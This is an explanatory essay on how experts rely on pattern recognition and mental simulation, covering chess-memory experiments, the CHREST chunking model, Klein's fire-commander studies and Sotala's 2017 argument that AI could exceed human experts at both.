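# Expertise as pattern recognition and mental simulation, and whether AI could exceed human experts in both

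## The claim and the terms it rests on

Expertise is the ability to do the tasks of a field reliably better than most people. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s, often in chess players, and they explain much of it by two abilities. Experts recognise familiar patterns, so they often know what to do without working it out. They also simulate events in their minds, so they can foresee an action's results or reconstruct how a situation arose.

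In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala argued from this research that artificial intelligence (AI) could improve on humans in both abilities. Sotala, who worked at the Foundational Research Institute (later the Center on Long-Term Risk), wrote the first version in September 2016, and the journal *Physica Scripta* published the revised paper. He was writing years before ChatGPT, about systems that did not yet exist.

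### A move at a glance

Suppose a chess master is playing White. Black's king stands on the edge row of the board, shut in behind three of its own pawns, so a white rook that reached that row would give checkmate. One black rook guards the row and also protects a black knight in the middle of the board. White's queen could take the knight, but a beginner would probably dismiss the capture, since the black rook can take the queen in return and a queen is worth about three knights. The master notices the move within a second or two. She has seen shut-in kings and guards with two duties many times before, and along with the pattern she recalls the usual response, which is to force the guard to give up one of its duties.

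Pattern recognition means matching a situation to stored patterns so that its meaning and a likely response come to mind without deliberate reasoning.

She does not play the move yet. If the black rook takes the queen, it leaves the edge row and White's rook gives checkmate. If Black leaves the queen alone, White has won a knight. But if a black bishop in a far corner can also take the queen, the black rook stays on the edge row, and White has given up her strongest piece for a knight. She would recognize the same pattern and be tempted by the same move with or without the bishop, so she goes through Black's replies to find out whether the move is brilliant or a blunder.

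Going through the replies is mental simulation, which means imagining how a situation arose or how it would develop after an action. Chess researchers call the forward, move-by-move kind look-ahead search. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* divides it into four steps. The player picks candidate moves, imagines each one with the opponent's replies and her own answers, judges the resulting positions, and chooses a move on that basis. Simulation can also run backward, as when an engineer works out how a bridge failed.

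Pattern recognition and mental simulation depend on each other. A chess position in the middle of a game commonly offers about thirty legal moves, so a player who considered every sequence of two moves for each side would face 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 sequences. If recognition narrows the choice to three plausible moves at every point, 81 sequences remain, and a master can drop most of those early. The player also uses recognition at the end of each sequence, to judge the imagined position without looking any further. Sotala makes the same point about experts in general: they use stored knowledge to judge what to take into account in a simulation, what they could plausibly try, and what effect it would have. One therefore cannot tell from a good move alone which ability produced it, and this complicates comparisons between experts and machines.

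The players' own accounts do not settle the matter either. A chess.com post, *Carlsen, Tal, Kasparov, Kramnik, Anand, All in Unison*, quotes former world champion Garry Kasparov as putting intuition first and calculation second, as a check. Magnus Carlsen, then champion, gave a different picture in Business Insider's *Chess champion Magnus Carlsen told us how he decides*. He described moving pieces around on a board in his head, but called his choice of move "partly subconscious" and said he sometimes did not know why he made it. Such testimony is weak evidence because, if recognition works without deliberate reasoning, players are badly placed to observe it. Psychologists therefore turned to experiments.

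### What the master has in her head

Expertise here means demonstrated results rather than reputation, because comparing people with machines requires a measure of who does the task better. *Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks* similarly says that an expert should show reproducible performance on representative tasks of the field in standardised tests. Chess meets that standard unusually well because players' ratings come from their wins, draws and losses. According to Scientific American's *The Expert Mind*, this ease of measurement is one reason chess became an important test bed for theories in cognitive science. Some scholars prefer to treat expertise as something a community constructs and confers on its members. That approach may explain whom people listen to, but it does not measure who does the task better.

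Expert performance rests on mental representations, which are structures in a person's mind that stand for something in the world and guide what to notice, expect and do. Sotala takes the idea from the psychologist Anders Ericsson and his co-author Robert Pool, and concedes that it is very general. In the chess example, the master sees a piece with two defensive duties where a novice sees a rook, a knight and some pawns. Her representation includes what the position means, which goal makes sense (get the rook off the row) and what should happen next if she is right. She uses the same representation to recognise the position and to simulate what follows from it.

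An expert keeps her patterns in long-term memory, which consists of a lasting store of knowledge and experience and the ability to retrieve the right item from it. *Exploring the brains of Baduk (Go) experts*, a brain-imaging study of players of the board game Go, describes intuition as recognizing patterns held in this store. The stored patterns are specific to a subject. Chess experts remember real positions far better than novices do, but Reingold and Sheridan (2023) recount that this advantage does not carry over to boards with randomly placed pieces.

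Working memory is the small amount of information that a person can hold and use at once. The master needs it as soon as she starts to simulate, because the board shows only the current position and she must hold the position after "queen takes knight, rook takes queen" in her mind. She must update that position with each further move, and to compare two sequences she must remember the outcome of one while she works through the other.

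Attention control is the ability to focus on what matters and ignore distractions. For example, a chess player who has just spotted a possible checkmate still has to look at the bishop in the corner. If she doesn't, an onlooker might blame her blunder on ignorance, even though she knows how bishops move. Sotala lists working memory, attention control and long-term memory together because research on individual differences suggests they may help explain why some people learn faster than others.

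### Neural networks, training, language models and search

Most of the AI systems that people now compare with experts are neural networks, or have one at their core. A neural network is a program built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. For example, a network can take in a chess position as a row of numbers and output a score for every legal move.

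A training procedure sets the weights automatically. It compares the network's output with a target, such as the move a master played in the position, and calculates how each weight would have to change to reduce the error. It then shifts all the weights slightly in that direction and repeats this over a very large number of examples. In reinforcement learning, a variant of training, the system acts and receives a reward for good results, and the procedure makes rewarded actions more likely. A chess program can learn this way from wins and losses alone.

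In older machine learning, people decided which cues in the data deserved attention, a laborious job called feature engineering. A chess programmer would have had to think of "shut-in king" and write a rule to detect it. Sotala attributes much of the success of deep learning, which trains many-layered networks, to its ability to find such cues with much less guidance. He compares this to how human experts learn to pick out the few cues that matter. Training produces a learned model, the structure that an AI system acquires from data and uses to make predictions. Sotala speaks of "mental representations" in people and "models" in machines because he expects the two to differ in various ways, even where they do the same job.

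A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. To write, it predicts one piece, adds that piece to the text and predicts again. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and, in many recent systems, to write out intermediate steps before answering. Its context window is the amount of text or other input it can take into account at once. The context window loosely resembles working memory, and the weights loosely resemble long-term memory. The weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so new information from a conversation is available to the model only while it remains in the context window.

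Search is an explicit procedure in which a program tries out an action, goes through the possible replies and the answers to those, and compares where the sequences end. Computers were good at this long before they were good at recognising patterns. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, examined enormous numbers of positions and judged them by criteria written largely by people. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined search with neural networks that suggested moves and judged positions, which is close to how a master combines mental simulation with pattern recognition. Search requires a way to tell what follows from an action. The rules of chess and Go specify this exactly, but no such rules exist for a negotiation or a burning building, so an AI system there needs a world model, a learned model that predicts how its surroundings will change, including after its own actions.

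### The question in two parts

Sotala asks how much more capable than humans AI could become, and how much time and how many resources it would need to get there. The limit of AI's capability could be very high but take many decades to approach, which would leave people time to adapt. AI could also pass the human level quickly and leave them very little time.

Sotala makes the first part more precise, starting from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formal version, an agent acts, receives an observation and a reward, and acts again. The more reward it can obtain across all the environments under consideration, the more intelligent it is. To do well, it has to learn which actions will bring reward, so Sotala treats capability as a matter of prediction. He then asks how much better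 than humans AI could get at using *small* amounts of data to learn which actions best further its goals.

He also assumes that human expertise in every field consists of predicting which actions best further one's goals. This assumption causes no trouble in chess, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning. It is more doubtful in work such as teaching or judging, where competent people disagree about the goal itself, so a record of good predictions would not settle who is the better expert.

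Sotala answers the first part by saying that the limits to prediction are real, but that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. His answer to the second is that we cannot rule out AI developing significant real-world capabilities in a relatively short time.

Both answers are about what is possible, so they are hard to refute. If a system fails today, a later one might still succeed. A success is more informative, as long as we know in what sense the system did better.

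### Three senses of "exceed"

An AI system can exceed human experts by getting better results on average, from the same information, or from the same amount of experience. Sotala's argument touches on all three, though he does not name them separately, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

**Better average results** means better outcomes over many cases, regardless of how the AI and the human experts reached them. The average matters because skill rarely guarantees success. In poker and warfare, examples Sotala takes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, the better player does better over time but can still lose any given hand or battle. One spectacular success or failure is therefore weak evidence of who is better. Average results may be all that matters to someone who only wants to know whom to consult. However, this comparison allows the AI every advantage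 it can get, including more data about the case, more computing power and far more practice.

To show that an AI gets **better results from the same information** as human experts, a comparison must give both sides the same evidence about the case. Chess guarantees this because both players see the whole board, but most fields don't. Suppose a program detects pneumonia more reliably than a group of radiologists, but it had each patient's blood tests and X-ray, while the radiologists had only the X-ray. The program's average results are better, but this comparison doesn't show that it makes better use of the evidence.

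One of Sotala's own examples needs the same care, because the programs and humans it compares had different information. He reports that programs using people's Facebook "likes" drew up slightly more accurate personality profiles than those people's friends, who relied on personal acquaintance. Sotala adds that more sophisticated modelling could probably predict better from the same data, but that compares a better program with a cruder one, not with the friends.

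**Better results from the same experience.** This comparison counts all the experience a learner had before seeing the case, such as the games it played, the texts it processed, or the patient records it studied. Researchers use the term sample efficiency for how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience. A chess master may have played and studied tens of thousands of games. A program that beats her after playing millions of games against itself gets better average results from the same information, because both see the same board, but it hasn't shown that it learns more from each game than she does.

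Learning in less time is different from learning from fewer examples. A program that plays a million games in a day has learned fast, but it has also used more experience than any human could. Sotala makes this distinction and suggests that AI could come to learn both in less time and from less data. The difference matters in practice because extra games of chess require only computing power, while nobody can supply a million large fires or wars to learn from. A system that needs fewer examples can also adapt sooner to a situation that is new to everyone.

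Experience is hard to count fairly. A person playing her first game of chess has already spent years seeing, handling and planning things, and a language model playing its first game has already been trained on a vast amount of text, some of it about chess. Which of the two looks like the faster learner can depend on whether we count only the games or also everything that came before them.

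## How experts recognise patterns

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. He found no large differences in how many moves masters and weaker players considered, or in how far ahead they looked. But masters were good at finding the right moves to consider, while weaker players spent much of their time analysing bad ones.

De Groot found a much clearer difference when he tested their memory. He showed players a position from a real game for five seconds or less, then asked them to reconstruct it. Grandmasters and masters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares, and performance fell sharply below master level. The players didn't know the games, so they couldn't have memorised the positions.

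### Five seconds at the board

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) studied what chess masters see in a few seconds. They tested a master, a Class A player (a good amateur) and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds, then set up as much of it as he could remember on an empty board. In positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the Class A player about eight and the beginner about four.

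The researchers also took pieces from real positions and put them on random squares. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. A better general memory should have helped the master on these boards too, so Chase and Simon concluded that his working memory was no larger than anyone else's, but that he could fill it with larger chunks. A chunk is a group of elements that a person stores and recalls as one unit, as a reader remembers "knight" as one word rather than six letters.

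The researchers timed the players to find out where one chunk ended and the next began. A player would put down a few pieces in quick succession, pause, and then put down a few more. Successive pieces placed within two seconds of each other tended to defend each other, stand on neighbouring squares, or be of the same colour and type. Pieces on either side of a longer pause were related in these ways not much more often than chance would predict. The same thing happened when players copied a position they could look at as often as they liked, except that the breaks came with each new glance.

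The master's first chunk in a middle-game position averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.6 for the Class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. Most of the master's chunks would be familiar to any regular player. More than three-quarters were pawn chains, clusters of pieces of the same colour, or a castled king (one that has moved to shelter behind its pawns).

He still scored well below de Groot's masters, and he complained that some positions looked "unreasonable". Some positions came from games between weaker players, and others were taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine new positions from a book of chess puzzles, he placed 81% of the pieces correctly, compared with 49% for the Class A player and 33% for the beginner. He recognised four of the nine but recalled those hardly better than the rest (83% against 79%), so remembering particular games doesn't explain his advantage.

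Three players are a very small sample, and their scores include some guesswork. De Groot had pointed out that a person could get more than 44% of the pieces right just by setting up an average position from master games. The master seemed to place his last few pieces where they ought to be rather than where he had seen them. Such guesses still draw on knowledge of chess patterns, but they make his score overstate how much he took in during the five seconds.

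### Random boards, again

Later experiments showed that the famous result for random boards was slightly wrong. In *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Gobet and Simon tested 20 players and varied the viewing time from one second to a minute. According to the curves they fitted to the results, a master who sees a real position for one second can put back 71% of the pieces correctly, and a Class A player 25%. On random boards the figures are 19% and 9%, or about five pieces against two.

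In *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) examined whether experts recall random material from their own field better than novices do, in fields including music, programming and sport. Experts outperformed novices in 49 of 55 experiments. In the 28 samples with enough data, the correlation between expertise and recall of random material was 0.41, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For games alone it was 0.42. Correcting for weak results that researchers may have left unpublished lowered the overall correlation to 0.29.

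If experts store many small patterns, they should have a small advantage on shuffled boards. Shuffling destroys the larger structure of a position, but two or three pieces will sometimes form a familiar arrangement by chance, and a player who knows more arrangements will notice more of them. The advantage is harder to explain if experts only take in a position as a whole, because a shuffled board has no overall structure to recognise.

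### How a program learns a chunk

Herbert Simon and his colleagues made the idea of a "familiar pattern" more precise by writing pattern-learning programs and giving them the same memory tests as people. EPAM (Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer), which Simon and Edward Feigenbaum started in the late 1950s, simulated how people learn nonsense syllables. CHREST (Chunk Hierarchy and Retrieval Structures), a later program, applies EPAM's method to chess.

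Both programs store patterns in a branching network of tests, where the result of each test determines the next. CHREST uses only one kind of test, which checks what piece comes next and what square it is on. As an example of a chunk, Gobet and Simon use a corner of the board where White has a king on g2, a rook on e1, and pawns on f2, g3 and h4. (Chess players label the columns a to h and the rows 1 to 8.) Suppose CHREST has already learned part of this pattern.

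1. The program points its simulated eye at g2 and takes in every piece within two squares, which covers all five.
2. It sorts the pieces through the network. It follows the branch for "king on g2" and then the branch for "rook on e1", where the branches stop.
3. It compares the board with the chunk stored at that point, which consists of the king, the rook and a pawn on f2.
4. The stored chunk agrees with the board but lacks two pawns, so the program adds the missing information to it.

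If White's pawn stands on f3 instead of f2 in another game, the program tests for the king and the rook and reaches the same stored chunk. The chunk now conflicts with the board, so the program creates a new branch, and from then on it can tell the two patterns apart.

CHREST takes two simulated seconds to extend a chunk and eight to create a branch, times based on experiments with people. Placing a known chunk in working memory takes only a twentieth of a second. The program therefore cannot create even one branch during a five-second view, and its score depends mostly on what it has already stored.

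CHREST builds its network by scanning several thousand positions from masters' games, so no programmer has to define a pawn chain or a castled king. But its patterns record only where pieces stand. Gobet and Simon presume that human players also test for threats and plans, which would give them patterns that CHREST cannot learn.

### Why chunks were not enough

Chunks as Chase and Simon described them couldn't account for everything that masters remember. Chase and Simon assumed that a master could hold about five chunks of four or five pieces each, which is just enough to explain recall of 20 or more pieces. Later evidence put the limit of visual working memory at three or four chunks, or 12 to 20 pieces, but de Groot's masters had remembered 23 or 24.

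Masters also forgot surprisingly little when they did another task between seeing a position and rebuilding it. In *Templates in Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon (1996) showed players up to five positions for five seconds each. Recall declined as the number of positions grew, but expert players still remembered more pieces than the original theory predicted.

Part of the trouble was how researchers had measured chunks. Chase and Simon's players used real chess pieces, and a hand can hold only about half a dozen. A player with a larger chunk in mind had to stop and pick up more pieces, so the researchers counted one chunk as two. When Gobet and Simon had players rebuild positions on a computer screen, masters recalled only three or four chunks on average, but the largest contained 14 or 15 pieces.

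They explain such large chunks as templates, which are chunks with a fixed core of pieces and slots for details that vary. Masters see the same openings over and over. After 10 or 15 moves of a familiar opening, many pieces are almost always on the same squares, while a few others could be in several places. CHREST can turn a chunk of at least five pieces into a template if more than three of the patterns that branch off from it share some element, such as a white rook.

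One template that CHREST learned has a core of 13 pieces, including white pawns on c4 and e4 and a black bishop on g7. In the position that Gobet and Simon use to illustrate it, the template's slots hold five more pieces, including a white king on g1 and a white rook on e1, which brings this single chunk to 18 pieces. The program fills each slot in a quarter of a second, so it can add all five pieces in 1.25 seconds, far less time than it needs to learn one new chunk.

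Gobet and Simon checked how much the slots contribute by switching them off. After a ten-second view of positions it hadn't been trained on, the largest version of CHREST replaced 84% of the pieces correctly with slots and 64.5% without them. Human masters scored between about 85% and more than 96%, so even the full program fell somewhat short. Its pattern of misplaced pieces also differed from people's, perhaps because people feel they ought to place every piece, a motive CHREST lacks.

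A good match with human scores doesn't prove that people remember the way CHREST does, since a different mechanism might produce the same scores. But CHREST makes predictions about timing, chunk size and random boards all at once, while rival explanations such as "masters process positions more deeply" are too vague to make any of them.

### How many patterns a master knows

The number of chunks in a chess master's memory has only been estimated. The usual estimate of 50,000 dates from the 1970s, when researchers extrapolated from a program that simulated the recall of a Class A player. Gobet and Simon arrived at a larger number. They built networks of 500 chunks for Class A players, 10,000 for players just below master level, and 300,000 for masters, choosing each size to roughly match what those players could recall after five seconds.

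The figure of 300,000 is therefore the size CHREST needed to approach a master's score. Gobet and Simon acknowledge that it isn't an independent measurement of masters. They thought the real number might be higher, because the program still recalled less than the masters did.

The estimate also depends on how general each pattern is. Players recall a position less well when it appears in mirror image, which suggests that a chunk ties its pieces to particular squares. If so, a player needs separate chunks for a castled king on the right side of the board and the same arrangement on the left. Players could need fewer chunks if they stored both as one pattern. If people store patterns as CHREST does, it seems reasonably safe to say that a master has tens or hundreds of thousands of them.

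### X-rays, birds and physics problems

A chess master's memory for where the pieces stood could be just a by-product of playing well. Radiology offers a more direct test of pattern recognition, because spotting abnormalities is the radiologist's job. Chudnoff (2019), in *Two Kinds of Cognitive Expertise*, describes a 1975 study by Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine in which radiologists could reliably tell whether an X-ray was abnormal without scanning its details, whereas medical students had to scan the details first.

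Eye-tracking studies have found that expert radiologists look at fewer places than novices do, make longer eye movements but cover a shorter distance overall, and look at an abnormality sooner. According to one explanation, the radiologist rapidly compares the whole image with a stored outline of a normal one, then inspects the places where the two differ. This outline resembles a chess template whose slots already contain the usual pieces. Both supply the expected details, so the expert can concentrate on the exceptions.

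Knowledge can also change which category comes to mind first. Most people take longer to recognise that an animal is a robin than that it is a bird. Chudnoff reports that expert birdwatchers identify the robin at least as quickly as they identify it as a bird.

Experts can also recognise patterns that aren't visual. When physicists first look at a textbook problem, they classify it by the principle that solves it, such as conservation of energy, while novices go by surface features, such as whether the problem involves a ramp. A drawing of a ramp doesn't look like conservation of energy, so the physicists must be recognising something more abstract than a shape.

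### When a familiar pattern misleads

In the CHREST example, the program reached a stored chunk by testing only for the king and the rook, although the chunk also contained a pawn on f2. If it has no time to check the pawn, it assumes that the rest of the familiar pattern is present and puts a pawn on f2, even when the real pawn stood on f3. Gobet and Simon identify this as the main reason the program puts pieces on wrong squares.

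People can make a similar mistake when they choose a move. In what psychologists call the Einstellung effect, a familiar solution comes to mind and keeps a person from finding a better one. Merim Bilalić and colleagues demonstrated this with a chess position that had two ways to force checkmate, one well known and the other shorter but less familiar. Strong players who had found the well-known solution said they were looking for a better one, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. When the researchers changed the position slightly so that the well-known solution no longer worked, strong players could find the shorter one, which showed that the familiar pattern, and not a lack of skill, had kept them from finding it.

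Mental simulation only partly protects against this. It can expose a blunder, as with the bishop in the far corner. But if the tempting move works, a master has little reason to keep looking, and she cannot simulate a move she hasn't thought of.

### Does an expert need mental representations?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that skilled action needs mental representations such as chunks and templates. In his view, beginners follow rules and deliberate, while experts respond directly to the situation as a whole, without concepts, attention or memory. The blog post *The Roles of Intuition & Reflection in Skill & Expertise* quotes him as measuring skill by the "ability to act appropriately in situations that might once have been problems". He and his brother Stuart accepted that chess masters sometimes examine a sequence of moves, but held that masters judge the resulting positions intuitively.

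Dreyfus's account fits self-reports such as Carlsen's, but players are bad at reporting how they recognise patterns. CHREST retrieves a chunk in a fraction of a second without anything like deliberation, yet it relies on stored structures throughout. The speed and ease of recognition therefore don't show whether experts use representations.

In *Expertise and Intuition*, Gobet and Philippe Chassy argue that template theory can explain why intuition is so fast and how experts grasp an entire situation, and that it also provides a mechanism for learning. Sala and Gobet add evidence from boards with randomly placed pieces, where experts keep a small advantage even though there is no whole to respond to. This counts against the idea that experts perceive only wholes, though they may still do so on ordinary boards, where their advantage is far larger.

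In 2011, the philosophers Barbara Montero and Cory Evans argued that even the intuitive side of chess is rational, in the sense that players can justify their moves. Gobet, in *Concepts without intuition lose the game*, considers both this view and Dreyfus's opposing one too extreme.

Chaturvedi (2019), in *Against a "mindless" account of perceptual expertise*, challenges Dreyfus's view where it looks strongest, on the ability to recognise things at a glance. He argues that attention, memory and conceptual knowledge are all integral to how experts recognise objects. Birdwatchers are a plausible example, since it is hard to see how "robin" could come to mind as quickly as "bird" for them without some knowledge of what distinguishes a robin.

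Some of this dispute is about what counts as a mental representation. If the expert has to consult it consciously, Dreyfus is right that experts often do without one. But if any stored structure that guides the expert counts, the memory experiments are hard to explain without one. A master who rebuilds most of a position after the partition has come down must have stored something about it. Dreyfus could reply that rebuilding a position isn't playing chess, but he would then have to explain why the ability rises with playing strength and mostly disappears when someone shuffles the pieces.

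## How experts simulate events in their heads

A chess player can work out from the rules what may follow a move, but a fire commander has no such rules and often has less than a minute to act. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues asked commanders of city fire crews about emergencies they had recently handled. Their decisions included whether to attack a fire or focus on containing it, and whether to send people in to search for residents.

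The commanders denied choosing between options, and they rarely compared even two. In the interviews they could name alternatives, but they insisted that they hadn't considered them during the fire. Klein's chapter in *Decision Making in Action* (1993) explains how they could still act sensibly, using what he calls the recognition-primed decision model.

### One fire, two patterns

According to the model, an expert who recognises a situation knows which goals are realistic, which cues matter, what to expect next, and how people usually respond.

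Klein gives the example of a fire in the basement of a four-storey apartment building. The commander judged that it was climbing a laundry chute and had only just started, because he saw no smoke from outside. He wanted to put it out before it got out of control, and he needed to know how far up the chute it had spread. He expected his crews to get above it in time, so he sent them to the first and second floors with hoses.

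The crews reported that the fire had already passed the second floor. The commander walked back to the front of the building and saw smoke coming from under the eaves. He imagined that the fire had just reached the fourth floor and was pushing smoke down the hall. He now recognised a different kind of fire, and all four parts of his assessment changed. His goal became rescue, and the front stairway mattered because residents could use it to escape. He expected that the fire might spread too fast for everyone to get out. He stopped fighting the fire, started a search and called for more crews.

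If a commander has a little time, he tests his plan before acting. He imagines his crew carrying it out and looks for anything that could go wrong. If he finds a flaw, he changes the plan, and if he can't fix it, he turns to the next most typical response. Sotala gives the example of a firefighter who has to lift someone out of a difficult spot. The firefighter imagines attaching the rescue harness in different places and considers whether each placement would put dangerous force on the person's body.

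The expert takes the first plan that works, even if a better one exists. Herbert Simon called this satisficing. In one of Klein's forest fire cases, a team was using a convenient road to move crews in and out. Someone pointed out that a slight change in the wind could bring the fire across it. The others saw the danger, so they closed the road and switched to a less convenient one without listing the advantages and disadvantages of each.

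Satisficing suits firefighting because a fire keeps growing while people deliberate, but it suits other tasks less well. Klein's counterexample is a military planner who has to work out the worst thing the enemy might do. The planner can't stop at the first plausible guess, because there may be a worse possibility. Satisficing also fails people who lack the experience to make their first idea a good one, or who cannot foresee its pitfalls.

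### When expectations fail

Expectations are useful even when they turn out to be wrong. Sotala retells another of Klein's cases, in which a lieutenant led his crew into a one-storey house to put out a kitchen fire. They sprayed water on the fire, but it had little effect. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. The main fire was in the basement beneath them, and the floor collapsed as soon as they had left.

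The lieutenant hadn't suspected that the house had a basement, and he first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. In a later interview he listed what had bothered him. The fire hadn't reacted to the water as it should have, the room was too hot for a small kitchen fire, and a fire that hot should have been noisy, but this one was quiet. (The floor was presumably muffling the noise.) He ordered his crew out because he recognised that this was not an ordinary kitchen fire, even though he didn't know it was in the basement.

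When an expert's expectations fail, they can simulate backward to find out how the situation arose. Sotala suggests that the lieutenant, given time, might have pieced together a story about a fire that started below the floor. Such stories can also be badly wrong. Klein discusses an Israeli general who had to decide what to do about a Libyan airliner. The general was willing to believe that it had strayed off course, until it seemed to prepare for landing and then fled west. He tried to imagine why an honest pilot would do that, couldn't think of a plausible reason, concluded that the flight wasn't legitimate, and ordered it forced down. It was a lost passenger flight, and most of the people on board died.

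Klein finds it hard to name a better strategy for the general, even in retrospect. But the general treated his failure to imagine an innocent explanation as evidence that none existed. That failure is good evidence only if he would probably have thought of the innocent explanation had it been true, and he had little reason to assume he would when the explanation involved a confused crew in a foreign cockpit.

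### What the interviews can prove

The lieutenant explained his decision after learning about the basement. The heat and the quiet may well have prompted him to leave, but he could also have put that explanation together afterwards. Dramatic cases are also a biased sample, because people rarely retell the ones in which a commander pulls out his crew on a bad feeling and the floor holds. The kitchen fire therefore shows that a vague sense that something is wrong can save lives, but not how often such feelings are right.

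Klein admits that he cannot prove the commanders weren't comparing options unconsciously, but he puts the burden of proof on those who think they were. He gives three reasons for believing the commanders. People are unlikely to manage a formal comparison in under a minute, every commander firmly denied making one, and the strategy they described instead made more sense. The last two reasons depend on what the commanders said about themselves.

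Such testimony may not accurately describe how experts make judgements. Jens Rasmussen's chapter in the same book describes laboratory studies in which stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and physicians named up to ten cues as relevant to a judgement but usually relied on only two or three. Rasmussen warns that real diagnosis differs from these isolated tasks, so the finding may not apply to decisions at a fire, but it is still a reason to treat experts' accounts with caution.

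People may be better at reporting their mental simulations than their moments of recognition. Chudnoff distinguishes between forming an impression, which can happen to a person, and performing a mental action, such as manipulating a mental image. Simulation is a mental action. A fire commander who deliberately pictured his crew on the stairs can remember doing so, but he may not know why the fire looked to him like a laundry-chute fire.

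Klein's group also counted how often people decided without comparing options. They coded interviews and observations from several fields, looking mostly at difficult, nonroutine cases:

| Decision makers | Decisions | Share classed as recognition-primed |
|---|---|---|
| City fire commanders, first study | 156 | 80% |
| City fire commanders, second study, experts | 48 | 58% |
| City fire commanders, second study, novices | 33 | 46% |
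| Wildfire commanders | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders in training | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

The 80% figure is inflated because the first study included trivial decisions. However, the researchers classed a decision as analytical if the person compared two options even briefly, which lowers the share counted as recognition-primed. Klein concludes that recognition-primed decisions are the most common kind and that less experienced people compare options more often. The figures support the first claim only modestly, since several are close to half. The direct comparison between expert and novice commanders is also weak, because chance could easily produce the difference between about 28 out of 48 decisions for experts and 15 out of 33 for novices.

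Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recording experts at work. *The Role and Impact of Mental Simulation in Design* (Christensen and Schunn, 2009) analysed what engineering designers said as they worked. When the designers began a mental simulation, they were more uncertain than usual about what they were simulating. This fits Klein's model, in which people simulate when recognition alone leaves them in doubt.

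### How much fits into a simulation

Klein also proposed that mental simulations have at most three moving parts and six steps, according to a passage from his book *Sources of Power* that a reader posted on Bookmate, an e-book site. A moving part is a factor that changes and makes other things change, and a step is a transition from one state to the next. The commander's picture of the burning apartment building fits within these limits, with the fire, the smoke and the residents as its moving parts.

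These numbers are best treated as a rule of thumb. Three parts is close to the three or four chunks that visual working memory can hold, so the limit is at least plausible, but the count depends on what one calls a part. An experienced commander may think of "a fire climbing a shaft" as one part, while a novice has to keep track of the flames, the draught and the doors. The number of steps also depends on how they are grouped. A chess player who foresees four forced captures may think of them as a single exchange. A fair test would have to define the units beforehand to prevent anyone from defending the limit by redefining them afterward.

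If simulations are this small, an expert has to choose carefully what goes into them. As the first section showed, recognition lets a chess player ignore most possible sequences of moves, and it eliminates more of them the further ahead the player looks. With 35 legal moves at each turn, a player who considers them all faces about 1.5 million sequences at four half-moves (two turns for each side) and 1.8 billion at six. Considering only three candidates at each turn reduces these to 81 and 729.

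A player who considers *b* moves at each turn and looks *d* half-moves ahead has *b* to the power of *d* sequences to examine. If she could examine ten times as many sequences, she would see about two-thirds of a half-move further when considering all 35 moves at each turn, but about two half-moves further when considering only three. So a player who is better at choosing candidate moves gains more from calculating faster.

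### Do stronger players recognise more or search deeper?

De Groot thought recognition made the difference. In his view, the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Chase and Simon built on this view. The psychologist Dennis Holding rejected it. He used computers as his model and explained chess skill by search, general knowledge and the ability to evaluate positions.

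One way to test these views is to give players less time. Burns (2004) reasons in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* that recognition is fast and search is slow. In blitz chess a player has five minutes for the whole game, which leaves little time for search. If players differ mainly in recognition, the best blitz players should also be the strongest overall. That result would support the recognition view but not prove it, because the players who recognise patterns best may also search best. The ranking would then stay the same even if search mattered a great deal.

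It is better to compare the same player's results with more and less time. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, examined matches in which Garry Kasparov played teams of several grandmasters at once. He had far less time for each move than in a tournament, yet his results were only slightly worse, so Gobet and Simon concluded that he relied mainly on recognition.

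"Slightly" is debatable, because a loss of about 100 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings would have taken Kasparov from first place in the world to about tenth. His results also varied a lot. When Gobet later added four more matches, the median was 2682 points, and the middle half of the results spanned about 200 points. The data also come from a single player, arguably the best in history.

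In 2003 Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared grandmasters' blunders in rapid, blindfold and slow games. The rapid and blindfold games came from six editions of a tournament in Monaco. Players averaged less than 30 seconds per move in the rapid games and played at about the same speed in the blindfold games, where they couldn't see the position. The slow games were between the same players, who had about three minutes per move. A chess program checked the moves and generally counted one as a blunder if it was at least one and a half pawns worse than the best available move.

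The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games, 6.85 in rapid games and 7.63 in blindfold games. Chabris and Hearst called the difference between slow and rapid games substantial and argued that search matters more than Chase and Simon had thought. The rapid and blindfold rates did not differ reliably, so grandmasters seem able to simulate a game almost as safely without a board as with one. But they may also have played more cautiously when they couldn't see the pieces.

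In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. The players had less than a sixth of the usual time but made only about a third more blunders, or roughly one extra blunder in 550 moves. If their skill depended mainly on search, he argued, such a large cut in time should have caused more blunders.

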